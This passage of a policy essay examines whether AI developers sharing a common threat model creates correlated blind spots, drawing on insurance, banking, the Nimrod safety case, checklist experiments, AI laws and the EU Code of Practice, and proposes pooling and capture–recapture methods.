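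Insurers have long relied on shared models. Earthquakes and hurricanes large enough to bankrupt an insurer are too rare for it to estimate the risk from its own claims, so insurers commonly use catastrophe models from a few specialist firms. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, reinforce this dependence because an insurer needs approval before it can use a model to set its capital.

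Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and Doyne Farmer built a computer simulation to test how the number of risk models in use affects the insurance industry. Simulated insurers collect premiums, hold capital, pay dividends and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Catastrophes strike at random in several regions. Every risk model is imperfect, but each has different weaknesses. The researchers ran the simulation with one to four models in use across the industry. With fewer models, more insurers went bankrupt, more claims went unpaid, and the industry made less profit. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it.

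Suppose there are 100 insurers and four regions, and each risk model badly underrates the risk in one region. If every insurer uses the same model, a major catastrophe has a one-in-four chance of striking the underrated region, where it would endanger all 100 insurers. If the insurers divide evenly among four models that each underrate a different region, the catastrophe endangers 25 of them wherever it strikes. The average number in danger is 25 in both cases. But when only 25 are in danger, the other 75 can take over their customers, and reinsurers are less likely to face claims from every insurer at once.

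This is an example of shared error, since the insurers' beliefs do not cause the hurricane. It is also a simulation whose designers chose to make the models wrong in different places. Real modelling firms may study the same storm records and underestimate the risk in the same region, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes in separate programs. A regulator that counted four suppliers would then overestimate how much protection they gave.

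### When the safest choice for each is riskier for all

Beale and colleagues (2011) showed that banks can fail together even without errors or panic selling. In their model, several banks spread their money over several assets whose losses are random and independent. A bank fails if its total loss exceeds a threshold. Each bank lowers its own risk by diversifying, but if all of them diversify in the same way, they hold the same portfolio and fail at the same time.

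An example with invented figures shows the effect. There are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset has a 10% chance of a bad loss, which ruins a bank that has invested everything in it but not one that has invested half. Each asset also has a 2% chance of a terrible loss, which ruins a bank that has invested even half in it. A specialised bank, which holds only one asset, therefore has a 12% chance of failing each year. A diversified bank, which holds half of each, fails if either asset has a terrible loss or both have bad ones. The chance of that is (1 − 0.98²) + 0.1², or about 5%.

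| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 12% | 5.0% |
| At least one bank fails | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Both banks fail | 1.4% | 5.0% |

Diversification more than halves each bank's risk but more than triples the chance that both fail. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see only the lower individual risk.

Whether the change is worth making depends on how much more damage a double failure does than a single one. Beale and colleagues let the cost of k failures rise as kˢ, where s is greater than 1 if each additional failure does more damage than the last. In the two-bank example, the arrangements are equally costly if a double failure does six times as much damage as a single one. It is better for both banks to diversify if the multiple is lower, and to specialise in different assets if it is higher. With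 more assets to choose from, banks have better options than specialising. They suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways, so that each spreads its risk without copying the others' portfolios.

### Which danger applies to AI threat models

The problem of shared error applies directly to AI. If a developer's threat model omits phone calls that use an imitated voice, its product is unguarded against them, whether or not its rivals use the same threat model. The simulation of insurers is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence on banks' portfolios, though it is less realistic.

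Shared reaction occurs only when developers' responses combine to cause a harm that no single response would cause. Common threat models could have a limited effect of this kind by redirecting attackers. If all developers train their chatbots to refuse to write fraudulent emails, fraudsters can't just switch chatbots, so they have a reason to use the telephone instead. But this mostly moves harm from one route to another, whereas banks that all sell assets at once create a loss that would not otherwise exist.

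Simultaneous shutdowns would be a closer parallel. Suppose a hospital uses one company's AI model to sort urgent messages from patients and keeps another company's as a backup. If an alarm from a shared test leads both companies to suspend their models, the hospital loses its main system and its backup. Either suspension alone would have done little harm. This danger comes more from common tests and thresholds than from common scenarios, and it grows as hospitals and other essential services come to depend on AI. Developers could reduce it by staggering suspensions or restricting only the dangerous capability, but a developer whose model really was dangerous should act immediately.

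Beale and colleagues' result applies to AI too, because the threat model that is safest for each developer may be riskier for all of them together. In the five-developer example, a shared threat model that missed 10% of pathways would halve each developer's risk but raise the share of pathways that all five miss from 6.6% to 10%. The shared model is better against a weakest-link hazard, where one developer's failure is enough to cause the full harm and further failures add none. But if one opening let an attacker strike thousands of organisations through every major AI system at once, the harm from the joint failure might outweigh the gain.

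The Fed's experience also suggests deciding separately whether to publish a threat model and whether to publish a test. A developer has to know about telephone fraud to guard against it, but it doesn't need to see the exact test cases. If it did see them, it might train its chatbot to pass those cases and little else, just as Barr expects banks to buy assets whose risks the Fed's models underestimate. But the banks' complaint about secrecy would also apply to a confidential test. If the test wrongly scored a harmless answer as help with fraud, the developer would have trouble proving the mistake. A panel of outside experts with access to the test, like the council that reviewed the Fed's confidential models, could catch some scoring mistakes, including those in the developer's favour, which the developer would have no reason to report.

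## Whether compliance displaces original analysis

Barr warned that banks would put less work into their own risk management once they could read the Fed's models. The same worry about AI developers can be put as a claim that evidence could refute: after developers adopt a common threat model, they do less analysis beyond it than they would have done without it. "Beyond it" means work on harm pathways that the common model leaves out. If a developer would have done an amount A₀ of such work without the common model, and does A₁ with it, then

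displacement = A₀ − A₁

and the claim is that this is greater than zero. Nobody can observe A₀ directly once a developer has adopted the model. Displacement also can't exceed A₀, so a developer that would have done no extra analysis has none to lose.

Displacement is different from gaming a test, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer that knows the mock clerk's questions can train its chatbot to refuse in exactly those conversations while its analysts search for new kinds of fraud as hard as ever. Correlated blind spots can also arise without displacement. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and many of them still made the same mistakes. Displacement can occur without gaming or a shared threat model, since a developer could run every test honestly, have no rivals using its threat model, and still halve its search for unlisted frauds.

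### Why analysis might shrink

The simplest mechanism is a fixed budget of staff time. Suppose R people do routine work that the common model would replace, C people are needed to apply the common model, and the company hires H more people to help. Everyone else does open-ended analysis. Then

displacement = C − R − H

With 20 staff, R = 8, C = 13 and no hiring, open-ended analysis falls from 12 people to 7. Hiring five more people would keep it at 12. Compliance therefore displaces original analysis only if the standard takes more time than it saves and the budget doesn't grow to match. Mengesha adds that monitoring for unfamiliar dangers turns into periodic check-ins unless somebody keeps funding it, which makes it easy to cut.

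Compliance might also displace original analysis because following a standard seems legally safer. In one experiment, jurors considered a failed audit in which the auditor could have used a decision aid. When the aid was highly reliable, they held auditors who overrode it more responsible than auditors who had not used it. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise following the standard. But adding to a standard doesn't override it, and an extra search for telephone fraud contradicts nothing in a common threat model. Legal safety would displace analysis only if developers had been doing that analysis for fear of liability and courts then accepted compliance as a sufficient defense.

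Writing down a risk that nobody else lists can also be legally dangerous. If an analyst writes a memo about the call in an imitated voice, the company does nothing, and a hospital loses money that way, the hospital's lawyers will want the memo as evidence. In *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability*, Reffett (2007) ran two experiments in which people acting as jurors judged an audit firm that had missed a fraud. Under certain conditions, they were more likely to hold the firm liable if its auditors had identified that fraud as a risk beforehand. *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks* points out that the published version of this research compared auditors who had identified and investigated the fraud with auditors who had done neither, so it did not show which step made the firm more likely to be held liable.

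This argument assumes that courts will see the record and blame a company more for a danger it knew about than for one it never considered. The problem would exist without a common threat model, but a common model probably makes it worse, because it gives a company an excuse for omitting a risk and makes any extra entry conspicuous. Staff might discuss the risk without recording it. The company would still have the analysis, but a rival whose chatbot has the same gap would be much less likely to learn of the finding.

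Anchoring can occur even without a tight budget or legal pressure. Analysts who read a list of threats before they start thinking may come up with variations on that list. The assumption is that they would have thought of more without it. Anchoring is psychologically plausible, and it is the easiest of the mechanisms for researchers to test.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when leaked or overflowing fuel touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. A safety case is a documented argument that identifies a system's hazards and shows how its operators control them. British regulations had required one for military aircraft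 since 2002. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Review's executive summary, describes how three organisations failed to address the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the safety case work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many there were. The hot pipe, listed as Hazard H73, was both open and unclassified. A Ministry of Defence team then completed the safety case and rated the hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the safety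 case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the result "paper safety". The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had played no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. People writing safety cases for military equipment generally followed a repetitive format and argued that the equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. The auditors who received these safety cases generally checked the process and not the substance.

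The Nimrod case, often the first example cited, fits the displacement claim less well than it seems to. The fatal hazard was on the list, so the failure was in analysing a listed danger rather than in looking beyond the list. If anything, that is more worrying, because it suggests that a developer could fill in every row of a common threat model without really thinking about any of them.

It is also unclear what the safety case displaced. The design flaws had gone unnoticed for decades before anyone had to write one, so there is little sign that it displaced earlier analysis. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the safety case diverted resources from managing safety. But the Review's chapter on the ministry's reorganisation, reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, describes falling resources and rising demands from 1998 to 2006, much of it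 due to financial targets unrelated to safety cases.

A review of one crash can't show how often safety cases catch hazards. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them and calls them invaluable when used properly. His review recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

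### Looking for errors with and without a list

Experiments can separate the effect of a list from the other problems at the Ministry of Defence. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software developers, to review code with two security flaws. One group got no special instructions. The others were told to look for security flaws, and some also got a checklist, either a general one or a short one tailored to the code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

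In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) planted errors in computer-generated radiotherapy plans. Eight experienced physicists reviewed ten plans without a checklist and, two weeks later, ten others with one. In a second study, 14 trainees reviewed plans either with a shorter checklist or without any.

| Who looked, and how | Errors found | Errors missed |
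|---|---|---|
| Code reviewers, no mention of security | 8 (12%) | 58 |
| Code reviewers told to look for security flaws | 44 (54%) | 38 |
| The same instruction plus a general checklist | 36 (51%) | 34 |
| The same instruction plus a tailored checklist | 47 (57%) | 35 |
| Physicists without a checklist | 27 (68%) | 13 |
| Physicists with a checklist | 35 (88%) | 5 |
| Trainees without a checklist | 21 (53%) | 19 |
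| Trainees with a checklist | 21 (70%) | 9 |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant and the trainees' was not. Some of the physicists' gain may have come from practice, since they all used the checklist second. For the code reviewers, being told what to look for made a very large difference, and the checklist had no detectable further effect. Some reviewers who missed the weak encryption method said they hadn't known it was weak, and a reminder to check the encryption would not have told them.

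These results favour common threat models, or at least don't count against them. A developer that had never considered payment fraud would probably find more of it after a regulator told it to look. But the checklist covered every error in the table, so the table can't show what happens to dangers that a list leaves out.

In research on auditors, *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011) compared two computerised aids, one of which gave users less freedom in how they worked. People with the more restrictive aid were worse at identifying problems that it didn't prompt them to consider. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of anchoring, and it suggests that the rigidity of a form matters as well as the risks it lists. A blank box headed "other risks" would presumably limit analysis less than a menu of risks would.

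Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud. Those with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors given a standard programme of audit tests designed less effective tests for the fraud than those who started from scratch, and were no more willing to call in a specialist. One possible reason is dilution, in which people's judgements become less extreme when irrelevant facts accompany the relevant ones. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) describes this effect in its review of earlier research. Someone who ticks "no" beside thirty warning signs may worry less about the two marked "yes".

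In an experiment, Van Rinsum and colleagues found that completing a checklist can affect judgements about matters it doesn't cover. They asked 55 experienced auditors whether a company's aggressive accounting methods were acceptable. Half first completed a checklist of whether the company had made all required disclosures, which has no bearing on whether the methods were sound. These auditors were more lenient, especially if the company's management had hired them rather than an independent committee. Readers might similarly give an AI developer undeserved credit for the content of its report because the report has every required heading.

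Forms that arrive already filled in seem to be a particular problem. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* replicates earlier findings about work papers that carry over the previous year's answers. Developers who report every three months on the same template will be tempted to start from the last report. Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, had 395 auditors look for missing safeguards in a client's procedures. Auditors with a blank form and a flowchart of the procedures found the most. Those with a blank form but no flowchart did no better than those with a form the client had filled in, so removing the prefilled answers isn't enough if people have nothing else to reason from.

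Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, 73 auditors either answered a questionnaire or wrote a description in their own words, and those with the questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses. This is probably because questions remind people of things they already know. Such reminders help with familiar weaknesses, and most weaknesses are familiar.

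On balance, lists tend to help people find what is on them, and there is decent but more limited evidence that they can make people worse at finding what the lists leave out. It is hard to say how far this applies to AI developers, because the auditors in these experiments worked on a set case, whereas threat modellers can take months, argue with colleagues and return to a list after they have forgotten it.

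### What current rules reward

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition excludes a person using a chatbot to defraud hospitals, and deaths of individual users in separate incidents, even if the total is large.

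Developers may analyse such harms anyway, but they get no credit for it under SB 53 and may take on a liability. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to a monthly search for unlisted risks and a rival makes no such commitment. If both skip a month, only the first has violated its own framework, which can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer either to do the search without including it in the framework or to skip it altogether. The law's whistleblower protections make it safer for staff to raise a neglected danger, but they are also tied largely to its definition of catastrophic risk.

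New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty rewards a developer for finding an unlisted pathway in advance. Incident reports can reveal one afterwards, if the event meets the definition of a critical incident.

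Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could reward original analysis more than any of the other rules, because an auditor can ask what a developer looked for and didn't find. But they could also repeat the Nimrod's history if auditors only check that a developer followed its own framework, since a thin framework followed perfectly would pass. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate.

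The White House Accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards don't exist yet, so it is not yet clear whether they will credit work outside an expected list, though the word "minimum" leaves room for it. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, van Rinsum and colleagues' result gives some reason for concern, because a completed checklist made auditors most lenient when management had hired them.

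None of the three state laws forbids or clearly rewards original analysis. They probably affect it mainly through staff time and what lawyers will let a company promise in writing.

### When there is little to displace

The best reply to the displacement claim is that developers weren't doing much original analysis in the first place. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five companies' frameworks from before any of the state laws and found that provisions for threats the companies didn't yet understand were largely absent. SaferAI also gave low scores for the search for unknown risks. If developers were doing almost no original analysis, a common threat model can only add to it, as the EU's Code of Practice seems to have done with harmful manipulation.

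Published frameworks may understate what companies do internally, especially if lawyers discourage promises. But someone who uses this to defend the claim that compliance displaces original analysis has to argue that developers do a lot of valuable analysis outsiders can't see. That argument is awkward for anyone who also wants outsiders to trust developers.

A standard can also free strong teams from routine work. In the earlier formula, if 12 of 20 staff do routine work and the common model reduces that to 8, the number free for open-ended analysis rises from 8 to 12. Shared studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, are the most likely way to reduce routine work. The gain in analysis depends on managers keeping the freed staff on the team, when they could just as well move them to the next product launch.

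Banking offers some support for both sides. Thomas Day of Moody's Analytics, a financial data company, argued in American Banker that the Fed's stress tests forced banks to build data and models that would improve their own planning. But he also thought that publishing the Fed's loss estimates was leading banks to aim at them, and that if the tests achieved nothing more, banks would treat them as a compliance exercise and the system would be more fragile.

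The reply is weakest for the few developers that do substantial open-ended analysis. Suppose four developers do none and a fifth has ten people on it. A common threat model leads each of the four to assign one person to it, and the fifth to cut its team to six. Total effort is unchanged. But if finding unfamiliar pathways takes a team of ten, nobody finds them any more, and for a best-shot hazard, the fifth developer's discoveries had been protecting everyone. An industry average could therefore show no displacement even though the most useful analysis had disappeared.

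### Data that would decide it

Researchers would need to compare developers that adopted a common threat model with similar ones that did not, using figures for both from before and after adoption. Figures for adopters alone would be misleading, because models, budgets and dangers all change quickly. If adopters documented 12 unlisted pathways a year before adoption and 9 afterwards, while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of adoption would be (9 − 12) − (11 − 10), or four fewer pathways a year. New York's $500 million revenue threshold allows a natural comparison between companies just above and just below it, but there may be too few of them for a firm conclusion, and the larger ones have already been under SB 53 for a year.

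Counting documents also wouldn't show whether teams were thinking less or only writing less down. Staff-time records, confidential interviews and planted problems like those in the radiotherapy study would help distinguish the two. An evaluator could give each developer's team a system with a known harm pathway that isn't in the common model and see which teams find it. If teams documented fewer pathways but found the planted ones as often as before, legal caution would be the likely cause. If they found fewer of the planted ones even with the same staff and time, anchoring would be more likely.

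Researchers can test for anchoring without waiting for any law. They could randomly give half of a group of threat modellers the common threat model and the other half only a description of the AI system, then count the valid pathways each half finds outside the common model. The experiment would take a few days and a few dozen people.

The other mechanisms take longer to measure, and there is little time to record a baseline. Companies that want to know how the White House standards affect their own analysis have until the end of January to document how much they do now. They have until 2028 to do the same for the Illinois audits.

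## Ways to combine a common core with independent analysis

Regulators can combine a common threat model with separate analysis by each developer. They can require a few analyses from all developers and let each developer choose the rest, or have developers work separately first and share their findings afterwards. They can also use the overlap between developers' separate lists of threats to estimate how many threats all of them have missed.

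### The EU Code's required core and open search

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act is vague about how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure. The European Commission released the code in July 2025.

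Companies can sign the Code or find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

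A developer that follows the Code:

1. assesses four specified risks, whatever its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation
2. compiles its own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic
3. writes scenarios for every risk it has identified, and chooses how many to write and in how much detail
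4. tests the model for each risk, partly with open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour
5. estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable

The core of four risks makes coverage comparable, so the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, can expect an analysis of cyber offence from every signatory. But it can't conclude much from a difference between two such analyses, because developers write their own scenarios and, as CSET points out, decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

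The open search is meant to catch risks the core leaves out, such as the hospital fraud. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and cyber offence as large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A false invoice sent to an accounts clerk fits neither definition. But the Code also requires developers to draw on a set of examples when they compile their own lists, and these include risks to critical sectors and to economic security. A careful developer would probably list the fraud. It could then remove it because older chatbots can also write a convincing business letter, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

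In the same way, a signatory could exclude the risk that its chatbot worsens mental health crises, because a chatbot doesn't need advanced capabilities to encourage self-harm. The signatory must at least consider this risk, since public mental health is among the Code's examples. None of the leading companies' frameworks clearly covered it in late 2025. The open search can still help if the risk is excluded, because the developer must describe the search to the AI Office, and an official can object to a recorded exclusion.

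Developers do the open-ended testing to understand a risk they have already identified. A tester looking into cyber offence might happen to find that the model helps with telephone fraud, but the Code doesn't clearly require anyone to test a model without a risk in mind, which is what Campos and colleagues recommend.

Critics of the Code have wanted a larger or more detailed core. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected that a draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text requires developers to look for such risks but leaves the conclusions to them. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the language on democratic processes too abstract and asks for concrete threats such as vote suppression. Concrete threats would be easier to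 test and compare, but they would also bring the Code closer to a set of common scenarios, and developers might then look only for the threats listed.

### Models that inherit an earlier assessment

The Code also tries to spare developers repeated work. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to some risk, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If this holds for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. A model qualifies if:

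- the developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different scenario
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't matter to the risk
- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

This is sensible when the reference assessment was good. But suppose the developer had overlooked the phone call in an imitated voice. Staff working from the old scenarios would expect no difference in the new model, and its scores would match the old model's because the benchmarks test emails. The new model would qualify, and the outsiders who might have asked about phone calls would never examine it. Several successive models could rely on the same reference assessment and inherit the same gap.

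A reference model may not have gone through the Code's full process, because models that were on the market before the Code was published can also be used, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. Safety benchmarks are also a weak point. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes them as still in development, although it recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models.

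A developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its parameters, so it will usually choose one of its own. The relief therefore tends to prolong one developer's blind spots more than it spreads them to others. The AI Office could limit the damage by accepting a reference model only if outside evaluators had examined it within, say, the past year. That would require enough evaluators with different methods. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should qualify. Very strict criteria would leave a handful of firms to check every developer's models, and those firms' blind spots would become common ones.

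### Fixed accidents and a wide search

Nuclear regulators have long combined a common core with a wider search for risks. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with a probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks.

For a nuclear plant, the guarantees cover a fixed set of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The designer has to show, on pessimistic assumptions, that the safety systems would cope even if one of their components also failed. Every plant of the same type faces much the same accidents, so a regulator can compare the results. In the probabilistic part, analysts list whatever could start an accident, trace the combinations of equipment failure and human error that might follow, and estimate how likely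 each combination is.

The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated designers' attention. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. This accident, a small leak made worse by human error, was closer to those the study's broad search had identified than to a large pipe break.

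A search is useful only if someone has to act on what it finds. In 2008, engineers at the company that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach almost 16 metres, far above the height the plant was designed for. The company had still not strengthened the plant's defences to match when a tsunami of about 14 metres struck in 2011.

The EU Code does require developers to act on the risks they find, but this gives them an incentive not to find new ones. A developer that identifies a fifth systemic risk must write scenarios for it, test for it, set criteria for accepting it and usually find outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The AI Office could ask for a brief first look at each new risk before the full duties apply, and could question any developer that never finds one.

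AI developers also have a harder search than nuclear engineers. An engineer can work through a plant component by component, but Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their models work. Developers can therefore seldom guarantee that a model will withstand a fixed list of dangers. A required core can make them examine the same pathways, but passing the tests proves much less about a model than it would about a cooling system.

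### Working apart, then pooling

Under pooling, each developer writes its own list of harm pathways without seeing anyone else's. A trusted body then merges the lists and sends the result to everyone. Because no developer sees a common list before writing its own, pooling avoids anchoring and keeps the variety of separate work. In the five-developer example, if everyone acts on the merged list, the share of pathways left open falls from 20% under a shared model to 6.6%.

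The trusted body has to keep every credible pathway, including those that only one developer found. The merged list can still be manageable. In the example, each developer finds about 80 of 100 pathways, and the merged list has about 93. Real lists would also contain duplicates and implausible entries. Somebody would have to remove these, and might also remove an unusual idea just because it is unusual.

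The AI Office could already do some of this. It receives signatories' reports with almost no redactions, and signatories must take its warnings into account when they look for risks. If one company reported calls in an imitated voice, the Office could warn the other signatories without naming it. Signatories must also take into account information from a scientific panel of independent experts, which met for the second time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

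Signatories have begun to discuss pooling their work, mostly their forecasts. The AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories in February 2026 and chairs it. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the taskforce's third meeting, in March. Participants considered combining companies' estimates of when AI systems would reach more dangerous levels of capability, and updating the combined forecast regularly. The Code already requires each signatory to make such estimates and allows it to draw on joint ones. If the estimates are combined anonymously, a company can give a frank one without revealing to rivals how advanced its next model is.

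Suppose five companies expect to cross a threshold in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36 months. The median is 12 months, and the company that said 36 learns that its estimate may be too late. But if one unguarded model is enough to cause the harm, the public is exposed from month 6. The combined forecast should therefore show the earliest date as well as the median.

Pooling forecasts also removes less error than one might hope. If the companies' errors all have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors, then the variance of the average of n forecasts' errors is

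σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five forecasts cuts the variance by 40%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by only about 50%. A badly worded question could cause an error that the forecasters share. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey on existential risk in which the wording of one question changed respondents' estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. The taskforce could guard against this by giving half the forecasters a different wording and publishing both results.

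At the March meeting, participants also discussed how to define realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation, for example through chatbots, apps or widely distributed AI-generated content. Developers would use the scenarios to design tests. Shared scenarios could weaken the Code's requirement that each developer write its own, since a busy company will probably start from the taskforce's version. The taskforce would lose little by asking for every signatory's scenarios before it circulated any.

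CADE expected further work to refine these methods. Its account of the next meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), mentions no decision on forecasts or manipulation. On 17 July the signatories discussed copyright, how to monitor models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Under these clauses, one company's mistake could let several others relax their standards at the same time, which is the kind of shared reaction that worries bank regulators.

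### Estimating what is missing

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many pathways they all missed. Biologists use the method with marked animals to estimate the size of a population, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain after two people have inspected the same program.

Suppose one team finds 20 pathways, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists.

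1. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 pathways, or two-thirds.
2. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all pathways, the first team has found about two-thirds of everything.
3. Its 20 pathways are then two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 30.
4. Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 pathways, so they have missed about 5.

The estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the overlap, or 20 × 15 ÷ 10. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. With an overlap of 8, about 10 pathways would have been estimated as missing from both lists, and with an overlap of 12, only 2.

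The bigger problem, as with the five developers, is that some pathways are easier to find than others. Let N be the true total, a and b the average chances that each team finds a pathway, and C the covariance between those chances across pathways. The expected overlap is N(ab + C), and the estimated total is roughly

N × ab ÷ (ab + C)

If both teams tend to find the same pathways, C is positive and the estimate is too low, possibly by a wide margin. Suppose there are 75 pathways, 15 of them easy and 60 hard. Each team finds 12 of the easy ones. The first team also finds 8 hard ones and the second finds 3. On average they would have 10 in common, as before. The formula would still give an estimate of 5 missing pathways, when the true number was 50.

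If both teams are given the same list of 20 pathways and add nothing to it, they have all 20 in common, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20 and nothing seems to be missing. A regulator that required a common list and then checked how well developers agreed would get this reassuring result every time. The estimate is useful only if teams submit their own lists before they see the common one.

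More teams help a good deal. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that uses the pathways that only one or two teams have found. With k teams, f₁ pathways on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two,

pathways missed ≈ (k − 1)/k × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If many pathways are on only one list, probably many more are on none. In the earlier example of 100 pathways, two developers would have concluded that they had missed one pathway when they had missed 13. With all five developers, about 8.2 pathways are on exactly one list and 4.2 on exactly two, and Chao's formula gives an estimate of 6.4 missed pathways, compared with the true figure of 6.6.

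The formula does so well there because all the hard pathways are equally hard. If there were another 20 that each developer had only a 2% chance of finding, it would give about 9 when nearly 25 were missing. So when teams tend to find the same things, a regulator should read the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 9 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop. (Teams that use very different methods can have the opposite problem, since a small overlap makes the total look too large.)

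The analyst also has to decide when two entries describe the same pathway. One team may write "imitates the supplier's voice" and another "makes fraudulent calls". If the analyst counts these as one pathway, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Developers therefore need a common format, with the same fields for actor, steps and target, before anyone can compare their lists.

### Keeping the core from becoming the whole

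A common list works as a minimum, like the output floor for banks, if developers must cover everything on it and can add to it. This would keep results comparable between developers and stop any of them from leaving out a well-known danger. The main objection is that developers could easily stop at the list, because covering it lets them say they have done what the rules require.

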